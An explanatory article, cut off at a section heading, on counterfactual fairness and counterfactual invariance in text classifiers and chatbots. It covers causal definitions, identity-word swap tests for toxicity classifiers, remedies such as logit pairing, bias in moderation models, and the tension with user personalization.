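# Counterfactual Fairness and Counterfactual Invariance in Text Models, and Their Conflict with User Personalization

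## What counterfactual fairness requires and what personalization does

An automated prediction or decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person's race, gender, religion or other protected attribute been different. (A protected attribute is a trait that most people find suspect as a basis for unequal treatment.) Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) formally defined this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*, with lending, insurance, hiring and policing in mind. Researchers have since applied it to software that reads and writes text, including chatbots. Many of these systems also personalize, which means they use information about a user to tailor outputs to that user. Personalization conflicts with counterfactual fairness because of how the criterion handles cause and effect.

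### The causal model and the definition

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a given person had been of a different race, so drawing definite conclusions about it requires a structural causal model. The model has one equation for each observable variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its causes. These causes are either other observable variables or background factors, which nothing in the model causes and which are usually unmeasured. A graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect summarizes the equations.

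Kusner and colleagues start with a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Their graph has four variables:

$$A \rightarrow X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$$

Here $A$ is the driver's race, $X$ is a preference for red cars, $U$ is aggressive driving and $Y$ is the accident rate. Members of one racial group are more likely to prefer red cars, and so are aggressive drivers, but only aggressive driving causes accidents. The insurer observes $A$ and $X$ but not $U$. The descendants of $A$ are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward, and $X$ is the only one in this graph.

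Let $E$ stand for the evidence about one person: the attribute $A$ has the value $a$, and the other observed features $X$ have the values $x$. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, whatever that evidence is,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid E) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid E)$$

for every $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take. The hat separates the prediction $\hat{Y}$ from the true outcome $Y$. The subscript $a'$ marks an intervention: strike out whatever normally determines $A$, put in $a'$, and let the consequences run through the other equations. $U$ appears in parentheses because the background factors remain those of the same person throughout.

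Both sides of the formula have the same conditions behind the bar, so the right-hand side still conditions on the person's actual attribute. It does so because the facts about the actual person are the only evidence about $U$. The formula equates probabilities rather than single outputs because $U$ can remain uncertain even when $X$ and $A$ are known.

### One driver, three steps

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let $A$ be 0 or 1, with the two groups equal in size, and let

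$$X = 2A + U, \qquad Y = 10 + 4U,$$

where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of $A$. Read $Y$ as accidents per hundred drivers per year. Both groups average ten.

Suppose the insurer deletes race from its data, an approach that the literature calls fairness through unawareness, and fits the best straight line from $X$ to $Y$. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 4 and the variance of $X$ is 2, so the slope is 2 and the predictor comes out as $\hat{Y} = 8 + 2X$. Now take a driver with $A = 1$ and $X = 2.5$, for whom the insurer predicts 13 accidents. The counterfactual takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

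1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the evidence. Since $2.5 = 2 + U$, this driver has $U = 0.5$.
2. Action: replace $A = 1$ with $A = 0$.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream. $X$ becomes 0.5, and the predictor returns $8 + 2(0.5) = 9$.

The same driver, with the same temperament and true rate of 12, is therefore charged for four more accidents as a member of group 1 than as a member of group 0. The insurer's average predictions are wrong in the same way, at 12 for one group and 8 for the other. Deleting the group attribute didn't prevent this because $X$ still contains information about it.

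If the insurer puts race back in, the best linear predictor from both variables is $\hat{Y} = 10 + 4X - 8A$. It gives our driver $10 + 10 - 8 = 12$ in the actual world and $10 + 2 - 0 = 12$ in the counterfactual one. The term $-8A$ cancels exactly the part of $4X$ that came from $A$, leaving $10 + 4U$. Kusner and colleagues prove that, for this graph, a linear fit to $X$ alone is never counterfactually fair, while a linear fit to $X$ and $A$ together always is. If the graph also has an arrow from $A$ to $Y$, or from $X$ to $Y$, the fit to both variables is not counterfactually fair either.

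A more dependable way to satisfy the criterion is to build the predictor only from non-descendants of $A$, which Kusner and colleagues show is sufficient. Intervening on $A$ changes only $A$ and its descendants, so a function of other variables keeps its distribution. The condition is not necessary. The predictor $10 + 4X - 8A$ uses $X$, a descendant of $A$, but still satisfies the criterion because the two contributions of $A$ cancel.

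In practice, very little recorded data about a person is a non-descendant of race or sex. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when predicting first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They judged that race and sex had affected both entrance scores and earlier grades, which left no usable observed variable, so they postulated hidden ones. One version inferred a latent "knowledge" variable behind the scores. Another used the residuals, the part of each score that race and sex do not predict. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with every variable, 0.894 for one that omitted race and sex, 0.918 with the residuals, and 0.929 with latent knowledge. The last two errors are five or six percent higher than the full model's.

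That is a modest loss, but the resulting fairness is only as reliable as the assumed equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that these equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

### Two group conditions

Other fairness criteria avoid this difficulty by comparing groups, which requires no causal model. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute: $P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)$. Equalized odds requires the same independence among people with the same true label $Y$, so a binary classifier must have equal true positive and true negative rates in each group.

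Equalized odds assumes that the labels are correct. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, and segregated housing ties neighborhood to race, so a predictor can have equal error rates across racial groups against the arrest label and still reproduce the disparity in policing.

Demographic parity is much closer to counterfactual fairness, though how close is disputed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two are nearly equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), a reply by one of the four people behind the 2017 definition, accepts that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity in the simplest setting, as in the insurance example, but gives a counterexample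 to the converse. In the counterexample, each person's score is how far they stand above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. The two groups then have identical distributions of scores, so demographic parity holds. Whether someone near the top of group 1 would also have been near the top of group 0 depends on the correlation between the results the same person would have had in the two worlds, which no data can reveal because nobody lives in both. If that correlation is less than perfect, some individuals would have scored higher in the other group and others lower, even though the group distributions match.

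Silva seems clearly right about the logic. Matching groups guarantees nothing about individuals without further causal assumptions, and a purely statistical criterion was supposed to let its users avoid those assumptions.

### When the input is text

An insurer can write down a plausible graph with four variables, but nobody has equations for how a person's gender shapes the sentences they write or the career their résumé describes. Practitioners therefore edit the text and compare the outputs for the original and edited versions, which form a counterfactual pair. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) took a list of words that name identity groups, substituted one for another and measured how far a classifier's score moved. They describe this as more limited than counterfactual fairness in general, and stress that they change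 words, not the identities of actual people. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) treats such edits as samples from a wider requirement, counterfactual invariance, under which an output should not change when any feature irrelevant to the task changes. It also derives conditions that can be measured in ordinary data.

In the insurance example, an auditor who copied the text method would reach the wrong verdict on both predictors. The auditor would change $A$ from 1 to 0 and leave $X$ at 2.5. The predictor that ignores race, $8 + 2X$, would return 13 both times and pass, while the fair predictor, $10 + 4X - 8A$, would rise from 12 to 20 and fail. These verdicts are wrong because the edited record describes a different person, a member of group 0 with $U = 2.5$, who is a far more aggressive driver than ours. Kusner and colleagues warn against the same confusion when they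 distinguish comparisons within one individual from comparisons between two people who share the same $X$.

How closely a word swap approximates a proper counterfactual depends on how much of the remaining text would also have changed. In a one-line forum comment that mentions a religion, hardly anything else depends on that word, so the swap comes close. Changing "Maria" to "Mark" on a résumé leaves the schools, the career break and the volunteer work unchanged, though a real Mark might have had different ones. Different outputs for the two résumés still show that the system reacts to the name, but matching outputs are much weaker evidence of fairness, because the system may react to the other details that tend to go with the name.

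*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) raises the same objection to changing an attribute in a record while leaving its dependent features unchanged. It instead has a language model rewrite the record, with instructions to update features that the attribute could plausibly affect. It then checks the rewrites against a causal structure that an algorithm estimates from the data, which the paper calls a proxy for causal consistency. The method therefore again relies on a causal model and on guesswork about what the attribute affects.

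Free text also makes outputs harder to compare. A classifier returns a number, which can be subtracted from another, but a chatbot returns paragraphs that vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) restate the 2017 definition for this setting in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They hold a prompt's content and template fixed, vary only the demographic expression, and require similar behavior rather than identical wording. Behavior here includes a response's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. They also acknowledge that no general formula extracts these features from open-ended text. Every experiment on chatbots therefore has to use a stand-in, such as a similarity score or another model's judgment, and the results depend partly on which one is chosen.

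### Whose attribute does an edit change?

"What if the person had been a woman?" can mean several things when applied to text, because a text can involve more than one person. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person being discussed, the person being addressed, and the speaker. In "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" the addressee is male and the speaker is female. The paper's classifier trained on the gender of the person being discussed was right about 70% of the time on that task and 68% on the speaker's gender, but only 44% on the addressee's.

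In text models, an edit may represent a change in the person mentioned, the author, or the user being served. A change in the person mentioned is the easiest to make, for example by replacing "gay" with "straight" in a comment or one candidate's name with another's. It concerns how a system treats people whom someone else describes.

Changing the author's identity in a text is harder, because identity shows in spelling, dialect, grammar and choice of subject. Replacing a signature leaves those signals unchanged. Kusner and colleagues make a related point about job applications with randomized names. They hold that race can be a cause, which some scholars doubt, but they interpret randomizing names as an intervention on one aspect of race, how others perceive it.

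The newest of the three readings concerns the user being served. The request can stay exactly the same while the name in the user's profile changes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls fairness toward the user first-person fairness and distinguishes it from third-person fairness, which is owed to people whom a system ranks or screens. In its example, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help write a reference letter for Emily. Swapping Emily's name tests whether the letter is fair to its subject, and swapping Lakisha's tests whether the chatbot serves its user equally well. A chatbot's user normally also writes the prompt, so the readings that concern the author and the user often coincide, but editing the profile and changing the dialect still test different things.

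### How a chatbot comes to adapt to its user

Developers train a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model, a network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages, notes that such a model may respond to a quiz question with more quiz questions, since that is what tends to follow in its training data. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these marks to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Some methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the preference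 pairs. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. How developers train the reward model matters for fairness. The usual kind learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so, as Demir and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees a common scale for answers to two different prompts, such as those of two different users.

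None of this training has to involve the person who later types a question. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines personalization as a process by which a system adapts its behavior to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. The simplest method adds text to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four versions of the prompt: the question alone, the question with a written profile, the question with passages from the user's stored history, and the question with both. To pick the passages, software converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

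Information about the user reaches the model through several channels, the most visible of which is a profile the user writes. ChatGPT has a field for custom instructions, and OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that users enter their role and their preferred tone and formats. People can write anything there, including their age or religion.

Stored memory builds up with use. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected applications such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account. Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that the user's name was the most common single memory, and that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

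Personalizing a chatbot with a user profile can affect people differently from personalizing it with memory of past conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 participants seek relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot that had an intake profile, a memory of earlier sessions, or neither. Several of the changes they saw were due more to repeated use than to personalization, but the two kinds of personalization led to different patterns in how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

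The remaining channel is inference from wording. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from memory with the example of Alice, who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A memory would hold what Alice wrote, while an inference would concern her role at work, relationship with her manager and state of health, none of which the request mentions. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) use the term "implicit personalization" for tailoring a response to such an inference. Their example is the question "What color is a football?", where the American spelling suggests the answer "brown" and "colour" suggests black and white. In their causal graph, the text influences both the meaning of the question and the user's inferred background, and both influence the response. Nobody can reliably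 locate that inferred background inside a large model and set it directly, so they rewrite the question in another group's style, keep its meaning and compare the responses. This is again an edit to the author, but it changes more than a name. Users control this channel least, because they still write in some dialect when they switch memory off.

Eloundou and colleagues outline arguments for and against letting a system use such information in the case of names. Names are unreliable evidence of demographic attributes, which favors ignoring them, but if the aim is the greatest expected benefit to users, adapting to likely attributes could sometimes help. The 2017 framework is partly compatible with the second view. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues discuss the gender gap in admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women tended to apply to more competitive courses. If one regards the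 choice of course as the applicant's own, one can let gender influence the outcome through that choice and forbid its influence along other paths. A user's taste in films or wish for simpler explanations might be treated the same way. Somebody still has to decide which paths are acceptable, because neither the data nor the definition of counterfactual fairness determines this.

Personalization makes a system's output depend on facts about the user, and many of those facts, such as name, dialect, occupation, or viewing history, are causal descendants of protected attributes. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form permits this dependence only where the protected attribute's influence cancels out, so a system that adapts to its users will generally violate it.

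## Swapping identity words in a toxicity classifier

Websites that host comments often screen them with a toxicity classifier, a program that scores each comment from 0 to 1. The score estimates the chance that the comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make readers leave the discussion. The site hides comments that score above some threshold or sends them to a moderator. When Garg and colleagues trained such a classifier in the ordinary way, it gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

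Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that screened comments for The New York Times and others, had the same fault. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) report in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* that it tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman" and "gay". Women and gay people use those words about themselves, so the classifier often censored people who were themselves the targets of insults on those forums.

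The bias comes from the training comments. Human raters mark each comment as toxic or not, and the classifier learns which words predict their verdicts. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that in one widely used training set, raters marked 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word "gay" as toxic. The word therefore helps predict a toxic label in this data, so a classifier trained to make few errors will rely on it, even in a harmless sentence.

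### Measuring the gap

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for a comment $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of comments produced by replacing the identity word in $x$ with each of the other words on a fixed list. Garg and colleagues say that a classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every comment $x$ and every $x'$ in $\Phi(x)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. To measure how far a classifier falls short on one comment, they average the differences:

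$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The gap for a whole dataset is the average over all comments that contain a listed word.

Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, repeated the work at Carleton College. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are straight" a score of 0.03. With "gay" in place of "straight" the score was 0.99, with "black" 0.47 and with "Christian" 0.02. If the list holds just these four words, the score of the "straight" sentence differs from the other three by 0.96, 0.44 and 0.01, so its gap is

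$$\frac{0.96 + 0.44 + 0.01}{3} = 0.47$$

The same sum gives 0.82 for the "gay" sentence, 0.47 for "black" and 0.48 for "Christian", and the average of the four is 0.56.

The "straight" and "black" sentences have the same gap, although the classifier rates the first as clearly harmless and the second as borderline. The metric measures how much the score depends on the identity word, but not which group gets higher toxicity scores or whether the scores are accurate. For example, a classifier that returned 0.5 for every comment would have a gap of zero.

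A classifier can satisfy equalized odds, the group condition that compares error rates, and still do badly on this metric, or do well on this metric and violate equalized odds. If people write "gay" and "straight" in different kinds of comments, a classifier can classify every real comment correctly and still change its classification when an auditor swaps the words. It can also give matching scores to all swapped pairs while misclassifying most of the comments that mention one group.

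### Three remedies

Garg and colleagues compared three ways to shrink the gap. The simplest, blindness, replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder before the comment reaches the classifier, so the gap for those words is always zero. But blindness doesn't handle pairs that differ in more than one word, such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", and the classifier's score may still depend on other words that tend to accompany a group's name.

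Counterfactual augmentation keeps the original comments intact and adds copies with the identity words swapped to the training set, each with the same label as its original. The aim is for "gay" and "straight" to appear in the same contexts with the same labels, so that the network stops distinguishing them.

Counterfactual logit pairing changes the training objective instead. The network's last step converts a raw number $g(x)$, called the logit, into a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary training minimizes a loss $J(f(x), y)$, which grows as the score moves away from the human label $y$. The method adds a second penalty for each difference between a comment's logit and that of its swapped version:

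$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over swaps, which Garg and colleagues approximate by drawing one swap at random for each comment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the pair that scored 0.98 and 0.02, the logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty for treating the two sentences differently is about 7.8 at $\lambda = 1$. That is twice the ordinary loss for scoring the harmless "gay" sentence at 0.98, which is about 3.9.

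They trained small convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 of 50 identity terms in training and held back the other 15 to test whether any improvement would carry over. They then measured gaps on short, harmless comments from a private collection. Zeng and colleagues did not have that collection, so they used a public one, Civil Comments. Only the trends are therefore comparable between the two halves of this table.

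| Method | Garg and colleagues, training words | Garg and colleagues, unseen words | Zeng and colleagues, training words | Zeng and colleagues, unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.179 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
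| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

In the original experiment, logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap for words in the training list. For unseen words, the best result was a small reduction, from 0.091 to 0.076. In the replication, the gap for unseen words fell much further, from 0.175 to 0.035, but Zeng and colleagues found that this network achieved its small gap trivially, by classifying most comments as harmless. All three remedies depend on a list of words that someone has chosen. Later invariance penalties avoid this dependence by working without swapped examples.

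Overall accuracy barely changed. Garg and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and every method scored between 0.962 and 0.964. But that measure covers all comments, including those that mention no identity group. On comments that do mention one, the methods that shrank the gap correctly passed more of the harmless comments and caught fewer of the toxic ones. Zeng and colleagues found the same tradeoff, with a much larger drop in toxic comments caught. Equalized odds improved for harmless comments but worsened for toxic ones. With $\lambda = 5$, the average difference between identity words in the share of harmless comments correctly passed fell from 0.084 to 0.041, while the difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

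The scores for the original two sentences are more informative than the averages. Logit pairing gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.14. Blindness gave both 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it treated them equally by flagging both. Augmentation left the first at 0.82 and the second at 0.11.

### When a swap changes the right answer

Swapping the identity word in "That's so gay", a common insult on internet forums, can produce "That's so straight", which is not a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual because the swap changes whether the comment is toxic. A classifier that gives both the same score must be wrong about one of them, and if it scores both as non-toxic, the group that people actually insult loses protection. A harmless comment can also have an asymmetric counterfactual, as when "black power" becomes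 "white power". Other swaps produce nonsense, as in Zeng and colleagues' example of a "black car" becoming a "transgender car".

The formal definition allows for this, since one can drop asymmetric pairs from $\Phi(x)$, but finding those pairs among 160,000 comments requires a rule. Garg and colleagues reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, while a comment that is toxic only because it attacks one group will often become harmless after a swap. They therefore focused on harmless comments when measuring the gap, and trained one version of the network with the pairing penalty applied only to those comments.

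The restricted penalty also reduced the gap on toxic comments, from 0.241 to 0.029, even though the network was supposed to remain free to distinguish groups there. The cause seems to be how the network stores words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and training on the harmless comments made the lists for different identity words almost the same, so the network could not distinguish those words in toxic comments either.

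Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught and the one with $\lambda = 5$ missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual. None of the 20 comments that only the $\lambda = 5$ classifier got right had one. So asymmetry accounts for about a third of the newly missed comments. The other two thirds look like a loss of sensitivity, which a better rule for choosing pairs would not obviously fix.

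The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness requires equality across all values of the attribute, but full equality gives wrong answers even in toxicity classification, one of the simplest text tasks. Later researchers have built entire benchmarks from questions where groups should be treated differently.

### Better swaps

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, replaced the harmless-comments rule with a test of how plausible the swapped sentence is. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. The sum of the logarithms gives a score for the whole sentence:

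$$\log P(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The method keeps a swapped sentence $x'$ only if GPT-2 assigns it at least the probability of the original, $P(x') \ge P(x)$. Because GPT-2 has learned common stereotypes, replacing "Muslim" with most other group names should make a sentence about terrorism less probable. The filter then discards those swaps, so training doesn't push the classifier to score the two sentences equally. Using GPT-2's bias to detect bias in a text is a neat idea. One weakness is that a rare group name lowers the probability of almost any sentence, stereotyped or not.

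Human checks gave the filter moderate support. From about two million posts on the social network Gab, the researchers selected 500 in which the original group name was the most probable one. Annotators from the research team tried to pick the hidden name from four options and were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When choosing the better of two swaps, they agreed with the model on 63% of items, compared with 50% by chance.

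The filter worked better than the older rule as a training method. On a hate speech dataset from Gab, the older rule, which applies logit pairing only to non-hateful posts, lowered the classifier's F1 score from 73.3 to 70.0, while the plausibility filter kept it at 73.3. F1 combines how much hate the classifier catches with how often its flags are right. The gap on neutral template sentences, here measured in logits, fell from 1.99 to 0.87 with the filter and barely changed with the older rule. But the gap on stereotyped sentences also fell, from 2.22 to 0.75. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count that as an improvement, but it looks like the same spillover that Garg and colleagues found, because the group name is supposed to matter in these sentences.

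A year later, language models were good enough to write the counterfactuals. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, gave Google's LaMDA model a real comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, the model changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. In another, it replaced "born transgender" with "born left-handed", which turned a later question about the political "left" and "right" into a pun. Software discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original, and people rated the rest.

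By the raters' standards, plain word substitution still did better on comments about Islam, producing a usable counterfactual for 84.5% of them, against 62.3% for the language model. But the toxicity score from Perspective API, the classifier under test, fell by an average of 0.08 when substitution removed the reference to Islam, and by 0.15 when the language model did. Substitution always replaced Islam with Christianity, and Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treated any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, which a swap between religions would hide. They also point out that people normally write "cisgender athletes" only when discussing transgender athletes, so even a correct swap can leave the subject unchanged.

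The rewrites come closer to the causal definition than a word swap does, because they change the details that go with the attribute. But they give less control over what else changes. When a comment about transgender people becomes one about left-handed people, the score may differ as much because of the new topic as because of the missing identity.

### Safety classifiers since then

The networks in the original experiments are long obsolete, and Perspective API will run only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms and chatbot developers now rely on larger classifiers, many of them language models. These classifiers also screen what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer.

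Later classifiers still showed this bias. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) applied the token-swapping test to five commercial moderation services in 2024, comparing words for marginalized groups with words for the corresponding majority group. Harmless sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. The differences were small for women and Black people, and words for Latino people often scored lower than the majority word. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. Relying on identity words also made all five services do badly on hateful messages that avoid such words. Perspective API missed 75% of one set of these messages.

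*Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) shows that adding a small model can reduce bias even when a classifier's internals are closed. The small model takes the scores of three existing classifiers as input and is trained on sentences with swapped identities, with extra weight on the groups that an earlier version treated worst. A language model writes the swaps, for example changing a Muslim friend at a mosque to a Hindu friend at a temple. The variance of the hate score within sets of swapped sentences fell by 66%, while the main accuracy measure fell by about 2%. The score for a request for advice to someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The score for a request for a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94, so in these examples the method did not simply make the classifier more lenient.

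Language models used as moderators now both flag harmless text and miss harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) put seven safety benchmarks into a common format and found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm outside the categories they were designed for. These figures cover many kinds of content, so they are weak evidence about identity words specifically.

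In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) isolate the effect of the identity word by filling each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, with seven group names in turn. They gave the sentences to four current language models from Chinese developers, all of which had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full suite. Once every group appeared in the same sentences, differences in false alarms mostly disappeared, but a difference in misses remained. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

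The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but this contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women. Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

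In GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the four models, most of the remaining false alarms for Black people came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, flagged reclaimed uses of two slurs at high rates and assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses to much the same hazard categories. Swapping identity words cannot reveal this error, because the same words can be friendly from one writer and abusive from another. To distinguish the two uses, a classifier would need evidence about who wrote the comment, so its decision would depend on the author's own protected attribute.

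## Counterfactual invariance as a condition on text classifiers

Word swaps work only for features that a program can find and replace. A reviewer's mood or a writer's dialect affects the whole text, and no list of substitutions changes it cleanly. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Victor Veitch, Alexander D'Amour, Steve Yadlowsky and Jacob Eisenstein show how to train a classifier to ignore such a feature using only unaltered texts, each with its label and a record of the feature.

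Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the label that a classifier $f$ should predict, and $Z$ the feature that should not matter. Write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, with exceptions only in cases of probability zero. $Z$ can be the genre of a film or the mood of a reviewer. If $Z$ is a protected attribute, the condition is counterfactual fairness. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that it matches the 2017 definition whenever the prediction is a fixed function of the inputs.

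### Splitting the text

A full causal graph of a text would need separate variables for its topic, tone, writing quality and much else. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the text into three parts, defined only by their causal relations to $Y$ and $Z$. For example, $Y$ could be whether readers vote a product review helpful, and $Z$ whether the review is favorable.

- $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part that $Z$ does not affect, such as which product the review discusses.
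- $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part with no causal link to $Y$. The choice between "great" and "bad" belongs here if readers don't vote on tone.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part that $Z$ affects and that also matters to $Y$. An enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, and the detail may make the review more helpful.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, if $Z$ takes discrete values, a classifier is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ exactly when its output depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the text that $Z$ does not causally affect. The result does not require identifying which words belong to that part.

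Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses the other parts too, because $Z$ often predicts $Y$ for reasons unrelated to the text. One reason is confounding, where $Y$ and $Z$ share a cause. Book buyers may write more cheerful reviews than clothes buyers, and may also click "helpful" more often. Another reason is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, then genre will predict the score. Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if the rest of the text adds no information about $Y$ once $Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp}$ are known.

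### Whether the text causes the label

Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the helpfulness label. A star rating works the other way around, because the reviewer already has an opinion and writes the text to express it. The direction of causation determines what an invariant classifier's scores look like in observational data.

The derivation uses two rules for reading a causal graph. Association passes along a chain of arrows, or through a common cause, unless the analyst holds the middle variable fixed. When two arrows point into the same variable, association passes through it only if the analyst holds that variable fixed.

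With a common cause $U$ behind the label and the irrelevant feature, the graph for helpfulness contains the path

$$X_Z^{\perp} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$$

Two arrows meet at $Y$, so $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are independent. An invariant classifier uses only $X_Z^{\perp}$, so its output is also independent of $Z$, written $f(X) \perp Z$. Favorable and unfavorable reviews must therefore get the same distribution of scores.

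For star ratings, the first arrow points the other way:

$$X_Z^{\perp} \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$$

Association now passes through $Y$, and holding $Y$ fixed blocks it, so the condition becomes $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. If $Z$ is the film's genre, reviews with the same rating must have the same distribution of scores in every genre.

The conditional version also applies when the text causes the label and selection, rather than a common cause, links $Y$ to $Z$. This case requires the association to be purely spurious, because conditioning on $Y$ would otherwise open a path through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$.

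The two conditions are usually incompatible. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are of comedies and half are of horror films, and 70% of the comedy reviews and 30% of the horror reviews are positive. A classifier that always identifies the reviewer's opinion correctly, and uses nothing else, is invariant to genre and satisfies the conditional version. It fails the unconditional one because it labels 70% of the comedy reviews positive but only 30% of the horror reviews. To equalize those rates, a classifier would have to misclassify at least 20% of all the reviews.

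### From condition to penalty

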